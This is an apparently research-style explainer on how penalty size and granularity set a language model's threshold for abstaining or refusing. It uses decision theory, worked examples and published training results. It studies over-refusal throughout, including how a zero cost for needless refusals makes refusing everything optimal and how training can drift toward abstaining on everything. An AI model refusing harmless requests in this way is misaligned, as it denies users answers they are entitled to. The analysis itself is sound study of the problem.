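# How penalty granularity shifts a trained model's threshold for abstaining

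## What sets the point at which a model should abstain?

A language model abstains when it gives no answer to a question or request. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, counts several behaviours as abstention, including admitting ignorance ("I don't know") and refusing because an answer could do harm. Developers often teach both through penalties, which make the model less likely to give responses that a grader marks as false or harmful. This training produces an abstention threshold, the probability of being right (or of causing harm) at which the model switches between answering and abstaining. If the threshold is in the wrong place, the model either states falsehoods and helps with harmful projects, or withholds good answers and refuses harmless requests (over-refusal).

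The threshold depends partly on the size of the penalties and on the reward or penalty for abstaining. Granularity, meaning whether a grader penalises a whole response, a single claim in it or a few words, may also matter. One hypothesis is that whole-response penalties make models over-cautious. Testing it requires a standard for how cautious a model should be, which decision theory has had since the 1950s.

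Suppose a user asks a chatbot what year a little-known nineteenth-century chemist died. The model can give a year, which has some probability of being right. Another user asks which household cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. Most people who ask this want to keep their kitchen safe, but a few may not, so an answer has some probability of contributing to harm. Both choices have the same form. Answering could bring a gain or a loss, while abstaining avoids the loss but gives up the gain, and the text of the question doesn't settle which one an answer would bring.

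Wen and colleagues treat both cases in one framework. A system designer supplies three functions that score whether the query has an answer, the model's confidence, and the fit with human values, each from 0 to 1. Some systems then apply a threshold that turns these scores into full compliance or full refusal. The framework leaves the choice of threshold to the designer.

### Chow's rule

The usual rule for setting this point comes from pattern recognition. In 1957, Chow worked out when a classifier, a machine that sorts inputs into classes, should decline to label an input. He developed the work further in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues give the modern statement in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2021). A wrong label carries a penalty of 1, a right label carries none, and declining carries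 a fixed penalty c between 0 and one half. If the likeliest label has probability p, giving it carries an average penalty of 1 − p, so the classifier should decline whenever p is no greater than 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it should give a label only when p is above 80%.

Work on language models usually puts the same problem in terms of rewards. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses λ (the error penalty), and abstaining earns r, which may be zero or negative. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

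p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ = (1 + λ)p − λ.

Answering beats abstaining when this exceeds r, which happens when

p > (λ + r) / (1 + λ).

When r = 0, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ). *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) both study this scheme. The threshold is 50% for λ = 1, 80% for λ = 4 and 90% for λ = 9. At λ = 9, ten answers that are each 90% likely to be right gain nine points and lose nine on average, for the same total as ten abstentions. With λ = 0 the threshold is zero, so a guess is always worth making.

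The formula can also be solved for the penalty at which answering and abstaining tie, which is p/(1 − p) for a question that the model gets right with probability p. If the year the model has for the chemist's death is 70% likely to be right, they tie at a penalty of about 2.3. A model trained to the optimum with λ = 1 would give the year, and one trained with λ = 4 would say "I don't know".

Changing r shifts the threshold as well. Rewarding abstention raises it and charging for abstention lowers it:

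| Error penalty λ | r = −1 | r = −0.5 | r = 0 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 25% | 50% | 65% |
| 4 | 60% | 70% | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 80% | 85% | 90% | 93% |

Changing r moves the threshold by the size of the change divided by 1 + λ. Going from r = 0 to r = 0.3 raises the threshold by 15 percentage points when λ is 1 and by three when λ is 9. The top left cell is a degenerate case because abstaining there scores as badly as an error, so guessing loses nothing.

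*TIAR* (2026) observes that the popular scheme of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer fixes the threshold at 50%, however hard the training questions are. *TIAR* replaces the fixed zero with a reward that depends on the model's success rate on the question. This reward is 1 when every attempt fails and 0 when half succeed. If it falls steadily as the success rate rises and passes zero at one half, the threshold stays at 50%, because the expected score of attempting rises through zero at the same point. The gap between the two scores is larger on either side of the threshold than it was with the fixed zero, which strengthens the training signal.

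The same reasoning applies when answers are not simply right or wrong. Soen (2025), in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, states that for any loss, a model should abstain when the expected loss of answering is at least the penalty for abstaining. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, apply this rule to numerical predictions under squared error. The optimal model then abstains if the variance of the quantity being predicted exceeds the penalty for abstaining. The general rule matters for long responses because they can be right in some claims and wrong in others.

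### Unequal costs and weighted examples

Chow's setting has one price for all errors. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a table with a separate cost for each pairing of a prediction with a true state. With two classes, positive and negative, the table has four entries, and the best policy is to predict "positive" once the probability of a positive reaches

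p* = (cost of a false positive − cost of a true negative) / (that same difference + cost of a false negative − cost of a true positive).

When correct predictions incur no loss, Elkan's formula simplifies to the loss from a false positive divided by the sum of the losses from the two types of error. The rule for factual answers is a special case, in which "positive" means that the model's answer would be right, and answering counts as predicting positive. A wrong answer (a false positive) scores λ + r less than abstaining, and a needless abstention (a false negative) scores 1 − r less than answering. The formula therefore gives the same threshold as before, (λ + r)/(1 + λ).

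Elkan points out that multiplying every entry in the table by a positive constant, or adding a constant to every entry, leaves the best decisions unchanged. The table therefore affects decisions only through the threshold, and training schemes that look different can set the same one. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, give a reward of 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which makes the threshold τ. Dividing all three rewards by 1 − τ gives the familiar scheme of 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, with λ = τ/(1 − τ). Their setting of τ = 0.85 corresponds to an error penalty of about 5.7.

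Costs can also vary from case to case. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank must approve or refuse a credit-card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, while refusing an honest one loses $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, while approving an honest one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15.5%, and a $1,000 payment once it passes about 3.8%. At either threshold, most of the customers it refuses will be honest. Cheng and colleagues write Chow's rule with a cost of abstaining that also depends on the input. The same reasoning supports using more than one threshold for a chatbot that handles both trivia and drug doses.

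Elkan's main theorem shows how to change a learning algorithm's threshold by changing its training data. An algorithm that picks the likelier class has a threshold of 50%. Multiplying the number (or the weight) of negative training examples by p*/(1 − p*) changes the threshold to p*. This works because multiplying the negatives by k divides the odds of a positive by k for every input, so an input whose true odds were k to 1 now has even odds, which is where the algorithm's decision changes. For a threshold of 80%, the factor is 4. An error penalty of 4 also gives an 80% threshold, because it has the same effect on the total score as counting each wrong answer four times at a penalty of 1. At the optimum, penalising errors more heavily, duplicating the examples of error and moving the threshold are therefore equivalent.

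Costs can be applied after training or built into it. Elkan argues that rebalancing the training set has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce, and recommends learning from the data as they are, then applying the costs to the estimated probabilities. Charoenphakdee and colleagues instead train a set of cost-sensitive classifiers, one per class, each with its threshold at 1 − c, where c is the cost of abstaining. They show that this set reproduces Chow's rule without estimating probabilities.

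### Refusing because of possible harm

For the question about cleaning products, let q be the probability that an answer contributes to harm. Refusing a harmless request costs D, complying with a harmful one costs C, and correct decisions cost nothing. Refusal then has an expected cost of (1 − q)D and compliance an expected cost of qC, so refusing is better when

q > D / (D + C).

With D = 1 for a needless refusal and C = 20 for a harmful answer, the model should refuse when the probability of misuse exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. It should answer if one asker in a hundred means to misuse the information, but refuse if the wording of the request raises that figure to one in ten. A developer who thinks a harmful answer is a hundred times as bad as a needless refusal would set the threshold at about 1%.

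At a threshold of 4.8%, a model that follows the rule perfectly will refuse some requests that are 95% likely to be harmless. Some over-refusal therefore follows from the penalties alone, and refusals of harmless requests show that training went wrong only if the model refuses more than the penalties justify.

If D is zero, the threshold falls to zero, and refusing is the better choice whenever a request has any chance of harm. Elkan gives a general criterion for such cases: if one action never has a higher loss than another, whatever the true state, then it is optimal never to take the other. Refusing everything is therefore an optimal policy under a loss that penalizes harmful answers but never penalizes refusing harmless requests. Granularity doesn't change this, because a model that refuses every request incurs no penalty whether the grader marks whole responses or single harmful words.

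Few developers train on such a loss alone. They usually add rewards for helpfulness, and these create a D because a refusal misses the reward a helpful answer would have earned. The relevant D is the overall penalty for needless refusal across every reward and set of examples used in training. Someone who sees only the safety data may conclude that D is zero when it is not. Someone may also assume that D is above zero when it is effectively zero, if the helpfulness data contain nothing like the borderline requests on which the model has to choose whether to answer.

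Some schemes explicitly penalize abstaining. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. On an answerable question, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1. On an unanswerable one, answering earns 0 and abstaining earns 0.3, or 1 if the model also explains correctly what is missing. Abstaining is therefore worthwhile only if the question might be unanswerable, since even a wrong answer to an answerable question scores better than "I don't know". A model that would answer half of the answerable questions correctly should attempt an answer once the chance that the question is answerable exceeds about 17% if it expects only the 0.3 for abstaining, or 40% if it is sure of the full reward. The penalty for a needless "I don't know" thus favors answering even some questions that are probably unanswerable.

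Moving a refusal threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. *RISA* (2026), which describes a method for correcting a model's refusals, tests a range of refusal thresholds. Raising the threshold slightly reduced over-refusal in some settings, but could also make the model less safe on harmful prompts. A method that reduces both errors at once has improved the estimate of q rather than just moved the threshold.

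### What the rule takes for granted

Chow's rule is optimal for an agent that has the true probabilities. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) write in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* that these cannot be known exactly in practice, and that the quality of the estimates strongly affects the results. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that with faulty estimates the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions, and that separate thresholds for different classes do better. However, an estimate only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. Charoenphakdee and colleagues observe that at a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%.

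Terven and colleagues illustrate how much the estimates matter. They took candidate answers from Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and released each one only if its estimated probability of being right exceeded a threshold, which they set at 65% and at 85%. One set of estimates came from asking the original model whether its answer was true and calibrating the result. Another came from a separate selector trained to predict correctness. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the selector raised coverage (the share of questions answered) from 20.2% to 30.9% with the same thresholds, and the error rate among released answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. A change in how often a model answers is thus weak evidence that its threshold has moved, because better or worse estimates can produce the same change. The selector's good performance did not carry over to a second set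 of questions, NQ-Open, where it still beat the calibrated estimates but scored worse than a system that always abstained.

The rule also requires someone to state the costs. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, which give thresholds of 50% and 99%, but Guan and colleagues note that in most applications nobody knows the real costs. Designers who do state costs can still miscount them. Elkan warns against measuring different entries in a cost table from different baselines, which is easy to do with lost opportunities. Under the scheme of +1, −λ and 0, a model that abstains on a question it would have got right already loses the point it would have earned. A designer who adds a 1-point penalty for such abstentions counts that loss twice and, with λ = 4, lowers the threshold from 80% to 67%. The designer may want the lower threshold, but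 the stated λ alone no longer determines it.

Stating the penalties in the prompt is not enough either. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 1 to 100. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions, and their error rates stayed above 10%. This is one reason researchers have turned to building the penalties into training.

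### How training applies the costs

Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest method, shows the model example responses and raises the probability of each token in them (a token is a word or a piece of one). Developers who want the model to abstain include abstentions in the examples. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) did this in two ways. It replaced a random 30% of the answers in one data set with "I don't know", and in another it replaced the answers to questions that the original model had got wrong. This procedure has no λ, so the mix of examples sets the threshold for abstaining. Among questions that the model gets right with probability p, replacing the wrong answers turns a share of about 1 − p into abstentions. A model that learned these proportions accurately, and then gave whichever response was likelier, would abstain when p was below 50%. By Elkan's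 theorem, including each abstention four times would raise that threshold to 80%.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of examples. The model produces a response, and a grader, which may be a person, another model or a program that checks the answer, scores it. An update then makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Since a raw score means little without a comparison, most methods convert it into an advantage, which is how much better or worse the response scored than the average for its prompt. The sign of the advantage determines whether the response becomes more or less probable, and its size determines the strength of the update.

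Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, obtains the average by sampling several responses to the same prompt. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) uses groups of eight. Suppose that eight responses to the question about the chemist contain three correct years, two wrong ones and three abstentions, and that λ = 4 and r = 0. The average score is (3 − 8)/8 = −0.625. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.625, each wrong answer −3.375 and each abstention +0.625, so the update makes abstaining more likely and answering, on balance, less likely. With λ = 1, the average would be +0.125 and each abstention would have an advantage of −0.125, so the update would make abstaining less likely. The model was right in three of its five attempts, or 60%, which is below the 80% threshold for λ = 4 and above the 50% threshold for λ = 1. Comparing scores within the group therefore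 applies Chow's rule, with the success rate among the sampled attempts in place of p. Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the spread of the scores in its group, which, as Bottman and Oblomkov note, moves the threshold.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, rather than from scores. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Wen and colleagues describe work that used DPO to correct over-cautious models by encouraging them to answer what they know and decline what they do not. The choice of pairs sets the penalties implicitly. If a needless refusal is never the rejected response in a pair, the data do not penalize needless refusals, and D is effectively zero.

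Reinforcement learning usually includes a Kullback–Leibler (KL) anchor, a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. DPO's formula includes a comparable restraint. The anchor keeps the model from losing fluency or general ability as it trains on a narrow reward. It also slows any movement of the threshold, because a model that began by answering nearly everything is penalised for learning to abstain. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) modifies the anchor because it gives the model a special token that stops generation and earns a fixed reward. The starting model assigns this token a probability of zero, which would leave the anchor undefined there, so the method computes the penalty over all other tokens.

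Finally, Chow's rule assumes that training brings the model to the optimum of its reward. Some results agree well with the rule. Bottman and Oblomkov trained models on logic problems, finding bugs in code and school mathematics. They gave a fixed reward for a safe response, meaning one that no checker could fault, and a different reward for a correct attempt. For the mathematics problems, the safe response was "I don't know". Chow's rule favours an attempt when the model's success rate exceeds the ratio of the safe reward to the reward for a correct attempt. In all seven conditions, no model whose initial success rate was above that ratio ended up settling on the safe response. Most runs that started below the ratio did settle on it, but some did not because the model's attempts improved during training.

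Mohamadi and colleagues varied λ and saw the expected effect. On difficult mathematics problems, raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of the total and raised abstention from nearly zero to 34%.

Experiments that vary r give a rougher picture. Jha and colleagues kept λ at 1 and trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with four settings of r:

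| Reward for abstaining | Threshold under Chow's rule | Granite-3.3-2B abstained | Qwen-3-4B abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

The first row fits the rule exactly. Each question has four options, so even a blind guess is right 25% of the time and no question is worth skipping. The two models differ in the lower rows, and the rule predicts some of that gap because, with no option to abstain, Qwen was right on 67.5% of questions and Granite on 46.8%. A model that could not tell its hard questions from its easy ones would do best to answer everything while the threshold was below its average accuracy, and nothing once the threshold was above it. Granite's jump between the 37.5% and 50% thresholds looks much like this. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the smaller differences mean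 little.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports a sharper conflict with the formula. Its experiment also kept λ at 1 and raised r, the reward for abstaining, from −1 to 0 over five separate training runs. At r = −1 the models answered almost everything, as they should. At r = −0.9 the formula gives a threshold of 5%, which should barely affect coverage, yet coverage dropped abruptly. Further increases in r then changed little. Che and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a model trained by gradient steps can drift towards abstaining on everything, even where the optimum is to answer selectively, so training does not always produce the threshold the formula gives.

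### What gets scored and what gets the credit

"Granularity" in a training scheme can refer to the unit of scoring or the unit of credit. The unit of scoring is the stretch of output that the grader judges as one item, which may be a whole response, a claim or a token. The unit of credit is the set of tokens whose probabilities a score raises or lowers. In standard GRPO, both are the whole response, because each response's single score yields one advantage that applies to all its tokens. DPO also treats each response as a whole.

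Suppose the model now makes ten claims in a short biography of the chemist, and all are true except the year of death. The error penalty is 4.

A grader that judges whole responses gives −4 to a response with nine true claims and one error. If most other responses to the prompt scored higher, training makes every token in this response less probable, including those in the true claims.

A grader that scores each claim gives 9 points for the true claims and subtracts 4 for the false year, for a total of 5. If the training method applies this total to the whole response, and the average total for the prompt is 3, every token becomes more probable, including the false year, even though the grader scored each claim separately. If the method instead applies each claim's score only to that claim's tokens, the false year becomes less probable and the true claims become more probable.

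A training method can also use the remaining combination, judging the response as a whole but penalizing only the few tokens that seem responsible for the verdict.

In Chow's rule, p is the probability that the scored item is right, so changing the unit of scoring changes which probability the model has to compare with the threshold. For the biography, that could be the chance that the year is right or the much smaller chance that all ten claims are. Changing the unit of credit does not change any policy's expected score. As long as the method assigns credit without bias, the optimum also stays the same, though the change can affect how quickly training approaches it and whether training reaches it.

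## What changes when one penalty covers a whole response?

A grader can combine the claims in a biography into a score in several ways. The four scoring rules below give very different thresholds for the same model with the same knowledge. The calculations are original unless a source is named.

Suppose a response can contain up to n claims, each correct with probability p. If we assume for now that errors are independent, all n claims are correct with probability p^n. A correct claim scores v, an error scores −L, and abstaining scores zero. With one claim, all four rules give the usual threshold of L/(v + L), which is 50% for v = L = 1 and 80% for v = 1 and L = 4.

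### All-or-nothing scoring

Under all-or-nothing scoring, the model either gives the full answer or abstains, and a single error makes the whole response a failure. If a response contains n independent claims, each correct with probability p, the whole response is correct with probability p^n. The model should answer when p^n exceeds the response threshold t, which means p must exceed t^(1/n).

At a confidence threshold of t = 0.5, a model needs to be 93% sure of each claim to give a ten-claim response, and 98.6% sure of each to give a 50-claim response. If t is 0.8, even ten claims require 97.8% each. A model that is 90% sure of every fact in a ten-claim biography should therefore abstain at t = 0.5, although it should answer ten separate questions about the same facts.

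These figures assume that a correct response earns the same reward however many claims it makes. If it instead earns v for each of its n claims, the threshold for the whole response falls to L/(nv + L). With v = L = 1 and ten claims, this threshold is 1/11, so each claim needs a probability of 79%, compared with 50% for a single claim. By Bernoulli's inequality, the probability needed for each claim never falls below the single-claim threshold if errors are independent.

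### Forfeit scoring

Models can usually write a shorter biography instead of none. Under forfeit scoring, the model chooses which claims to make, but an error in any of them wipes out the value V of all the others and costs L as well. If the claims so far are all correct with probability P, the expected score is P(V + L) − L. Adding a claim worth v changes this to Pp(V + v + L) − L, which is an improvement when

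p > (V + L) / (V + v + L).

P cancels out because adding a claim to a response that already contains an error doesn't change its score. The confidence the model needs to add a claim rises with the value the response has already accumulated. With v = L = 1, the threshold is 50% for the first claim, 67% for the second and 91% for the tenth.

In terms of odds, the same condition is that p/(1 − p) must exceed (V + L)/v. A model that is 85% sure of each claim has odds of about 5.7 to 1, so with v = L = 1 it should make five claims and stop. If all claims are worth the same but the model is surer of some than others, it should start with the surest. Forfeit scoring therefore favours short answers in cases where all-or-nothing scoring would often favour abstaining.

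Some training rewards give nothing for extra claims. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the response and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. In the formula, v is then zero and the threshold is 100%, so the best strategy is to claim as little as possible. When Luo and colleagues train with this reward, they include the KL anchor, which works against this reduction in claims.

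### Flat-charge scoring

A grader can also let correct claims keep their value and subtract L once if the response contains any error, however many there are. Adding a claim then gains pv on average and raises the chance of incurring the charge by P(1 − p). It is worth adding when

p > LP / (v + LP).

With v = 1 and L = 4, the threshold is 80% when P = 1, 67% when P = 0.5 and 29% when P = 0.1. Once a response probably contains an error, further errors add almost nothing to the expected penalty. A penalty on the whole response can therefore make a model abstain too rarely as well as too often.

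Looking at one claim at a time understates this effect. Suppose the penalty L is 4 and the model is 60% sure of each of ten claims. One claim alone would score 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 on average, which is worse than abstaining. All ten together earn 6 on average and lose at most 4, so the full answer beats abstaining. When all the claims are equally certain, the expected score is a convex function of their number, so the best response contains either all of them or none. For ten claims, answering becomes better than abstaining when the probability that each claim is correct exceeds about 40%, half the threshold for a single claim.

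### Per-claim scoring

If the grader subtracts L for every error and correct claims keep their value v, the decision to include one claim no longer depends on the others. Each claim's threshold is L/(v + L), regardless of the length of the response.

Luo and colleagues derive this threshold for the steps of a model's reasoning, where the model decides which steps to carry into its final answer. They show that if the estimated probability is never more than ε from the true one, the loss from wrong decisions is at most (v + L)ε per step. With v = 1 and L = 4, estimates that are off by up to five percentage points lead to a loss of at most 0.25 per step. In their experiments, they chose the threshold by trying several values rather than calculating it from stated penalties.

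The table shows how many of ten equally certain claims the best policy makes under each rule, with v = 1 and L = 4. A fully correct response scores 10 under every rule.

| Scoring rule | p = 30% | p = 60% | p = 85% | p = 92% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Forfeit | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Flat charge | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Per claim | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

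Three of these rules apply a single penalty to the whole response, but one makes the model less cautious than per-claim scoring and two make it more cautious. The threshold rises if an error also cancels the credit for correct claims, and falls if it doesn't. Extra caution leads to a shorter response if the model can give a partial answer, and to no response if it can't. An experiment that compares whole-response with claim-level penalties is hard to interpret without these two details.

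If the reward is instead the share of claims that are correct, adding a claim raises the expected reward only if that claim is more likely to be right than the average of those already there. The best response is then the single claim the model is surest of. Luo and colleagues describe a reward that adds a bonus to this share to discourage very short responses. The bonus grows with the number of supported claims.

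### Correlated errors

Errors in a biography are rarely independent. A model that confuses the chemist with a namesake will get most of the facts wrong, while one that has the right person may get most of them right.

Correlation of this kind weakens the effect of all-or-nothing scoring. If ten claims are always all right or all wrong, the response is correct with probability p instead of p^10. With t = 0.5, the threshold for each claim falls from 93% to 50%. If the claims are linked like this half the time and independent the other half, the threshold is about 84%. Errors can also exclude each other, so that a response never contains more than one, and the threshold then rises to 95%.

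When the reward grows with length, correlation between claims can reverse the effect. A response that earns ten points if right and loses one if wrong is worth giving whenever it has more than a 9% chance of being right. If its claims are either all right or all wrong, 9% is also the threshold for each claim, compared with 50% under per-claim scoring.

Under forfeit scoring, p becomes the probability that the new claim is right given that the earlier ones are right. A claim that follows logically from an earlier one has p = 1 and is always safe to add. Correlation between claims doesn't affect per-claim scoring, because the expected total is the sum of each claim's expected score.

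Dependence can also change which answer is best. *Multilabel Classification with Partial Abstention* (Nguyen and Hüllermeier, 2021) gives an example with three yes-or-no labels. Each label is "yes" with probability 9/16, so "yes" is the best guess for each one separately. But the most likely combination is "no" for all three, with probability 1/4, while "yes" for all three has a probability of only 3/16. Under a grader that accepts only a fully correct combination, the best answer is therefore "no" for all three, even though each "no" is more likely wrong than right.

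### A harmless answer with one risky passage

The same calculations apply to answers that could do harm, with "correct" replaced by "harmless". Suppose the answer to the question about cleaning products has ten equally useful passages. Nine cover storage, labels and ventilation, and each is 99.9% likely to be harmless. The tenth explains the dangerous reaction in detail and has a 10% chance of contributing to harm. As before, a harmless full answer scores 1 and a harmful one scores −20, so the model should refuse if the probability of harm exceeds 4.8%.

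Under all-or-nothing scoring, the full answer has an 11% chance of contributing to harm, so the model should refuse, and the user loses nine useful passages because of the tenth.

Under forfeit scoring, the model can leave out the risky tenth passage. Each passage is worth 0.1, so the required probability of being harmless rises from 99.50% for the first passage to 99.52% for the tenth. Only the risky passage fails to meet this standard. The partial answer scores 0.71 on average, compared with 0 for a refusal and −1.27 for the full answer.

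The threshold barely moves because a loss of 20 is so much larger than the value at stake in the other passages. Per-claim scoring would set the threshold at 99.50% throughout and lead to the same partial answer. In this example, the model over-refuses because it can only answer in full or refuse. Once it can give a partial answer, a finer penalty doesn't change its response. Experiments are needed to find out whether safety training teaches models to give partial answers.

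Correlation also matters, because one person's intentions can determine whether several passages do harm. Two passages that each carry a 3% risk have a combined risk of 5.9% if the risks are independent, which is enough for a refusal under all-or-nothing scoring. If both passages do harm only when the same few people receive them, the combined risk is 3%, and the model should answer.

### Proofs about partial abstention

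Researchers studied partial answers in multi-label classification before they became an issue for chatbots. In this task, a system decides which of many labels apply to an item, such as "sea" or "sunset" for a photograph. Nguyen and Hüllermeier let the system abstain on any subset of the labels. The total loss is the ordinary loss on the labels it predicts, plus a penalty that depends on the number of abstentions.

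They prove that when the loss counts wrong labels and adds a fixed penalty c for each abstention, the best policy is to predict a label whenever its more likely value has a probability of at least 1 − c. This is Chow's rule applied to each label separately, and it holds even if the labels depend on each other. This case corresponds to per-claim scoring.

They also analyze a loss that is 1 if any predicted label is wrong, however many are wrong, again with a penalty for abstentions. Assuming the labels are independent given the input, they prove that the best prediction keeps the d most certain labels for some d, which can be found by comparing every possible d. This is the closest published setup to flat-charge scoring, but it differs because predicting a label wrongly still avoids the penalty for abstaining on it.

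Their loss implies a threshold for predicting the next label. Let P be the probability that all labels predicted so far are correct, and p the probability that the next one is too, given that they are. With a fixed penalty c per abstention, predicting the next label avoids c but adds P(1 − p) to the chance of a first error, so it lowers the expected loss when p exceeds 1 − c/P. At c = 0.1, the threshold is 90% when P = 1 and 80% when P = 0.5. Once P is below 0.2, the threshold is below 50%, and the likelier value of a yes-or-no label always meets it. Checking only the next label can end the search too early, as in the example with ten claims at 60%, so the search has to compare every d.

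In *Reliable Multilabel Classification*, Nguyen and Hüllermeier (2019) also propose that a scoring rule should never increase the loss when an abstention replaces a wrong prediction. The all-or-nothing loss with a penalty of c per abstention fails this test. If two labels are wrong, abstaining on one of them adds c to the loss and removes nothing. They point out that the F-measure, a common score that combines precision and recall, can have the same flaw. A model trained on such a score can lose points for withholding a false claim.

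Their experiments used six standard data sets with 6 to 174 labels. When the loss counted wrong labels, partial abstention often did much better than predicting every label or abstaining on all of them.

In *Structured Output Learning with Abstention*, Garcia, Essid and colleagues (2018) study outputs whose parts form a hierarchy, such as the opinions in a review, arranged from general topics to specific ones. They start from a loss that penalizes an error only if the item above it in the hierarchy is right, so a mistake near the top brings no further penalties lower down. Within one branch, this works much like a flat penalty. They add a penalty for abstaining on an item, and a further "regret" penalty if the model then gets the item below it wrong. A designer can therefore let the model skip a hard general question to answer an easier specific one, and still discourage needless skipping.

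Garcia and colleagues' main theorem concerns learning and gives no simple threshold. Their method first uses regression to estimate the features of the true output that matter for the loss, then picks the combination of labels and abstentions with the lowest estimated loss. They prove that the gap between this policy's expected loss and the best possible one is at most a constant times the square root of the regression's excess error. Better estimates therefore bring the policy closer to the optimum for whatever penalties the designer sets.

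### Removing doubtful claims

A designer who cannot decide how heavily to penalize errors can instead set a target for how often responses should contain none. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) does this by deleting claims from a finished response. A language model writes an answer, splits it into claims and gives each claim a confidence score. In the best-performing version, the score is the number of times the claim appears in five other answers to the same prompt. The method then removes every claim that scores below a cut-off and combines the rest into a new response.

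The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past errors to give a guarantee about new cases. For each of n responses that people have checked, the method finds the lowest cut-off for which no false claim survives at that value or any higher one. It sorts these cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of responses allowed to contain an error. With 49 responses and α = 0.2, this is the 40th cut-off.

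Mohri and Hashimoto prove that the claims remaining in a new response are all correct with probability at least 1 − α. The proof requires the new prompt and the examples to be exchangeable, which roughly means they come from the same source in no particular order. It does not require well-calibrated confidence scores or independent errors. If the scores are poor, the method deletes more true claims. In the worst case it deletes every claim, and the guarantee still holds because an empty response counts as correct.

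The 80% guarantee is an average over prompts and possible sets of examples, so the rate can be lower for some topics. Responses about obscure chemists, for example, may be fully correct less often than responses about famous ones. In tests with 25 examples for setting the cut-off, the share of fully correct responses had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across sets of examples.

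Here, one false claim makes the whole response a failure, but the method can withhold individual claims. Mohri and Hashimoto applied it to 50 GPT-4 responses from each of three data sets. For biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of responses without an error from about 25% to about 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share by 15 points. Most biographies lost about half their claims, so the method was not just deleting a few difficult responses. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the method removed his date of birth and a count of award nominations but kept the account of his career.

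This method uses one cut-off for all responses, whereas forfeit scoring weighs each claim's value against its risk and requires more certainty as a response grows. Mohri and Hashimoto also proved a version that requires at least a chosen fraction of the remaining claims to be correct, but found that this relaxation brought only small gains.

Deleting claims is harder when they depend on each other, as the steps of a calculation do. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to reasoning. It calls Mohri and Hashimoto's score independent because that score checks each claim against the truth separately.

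A model can also make a doubtful claim vaguer. Suppose it is 60% sure of the exact year of the chemist's death and 90% sure of the decade, and the decade is worth half as much as the year. With per-claim scoring and L = 1, the year scores 0.2 on average and the decade 0.35. With L = 4, the year scores −1 and the decade 0.05, so a model that would otherwise abstain should name the decade. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) trains models to do this and counts a correct but coarser answer as correct. The benefit depended on the model. A fine-tuned Qwen model did better than always saying "I don't know" more often than it did worse. Fine-tuning gave a Gemma model more correct answers but also more errors, and shifted the same comparison in favour of always abstaining.

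### Stopping partway through

All these policies choose what to include as if the model's probabilities were known in advance. In practice, a model's chances often become clearer as it writes. *Knowing When to Quit* analyses a rule for deciding after every token whether to continue. A small network reads the model's internal activations and estimates the chance of ending with a correct answer, given the text so far. The model stops when this estimate falls below the fixed reward for abstaining.

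With accurate estimates, this rule scores at least as well on average as always finishing, and strictly better if the chance of success ever falls below the reward for abstaining. It also does at least as well as deciding before the first token. It is sure to do as well as a rule that decides at a fixed later point only if responses that look bad early cannot recover by that point.

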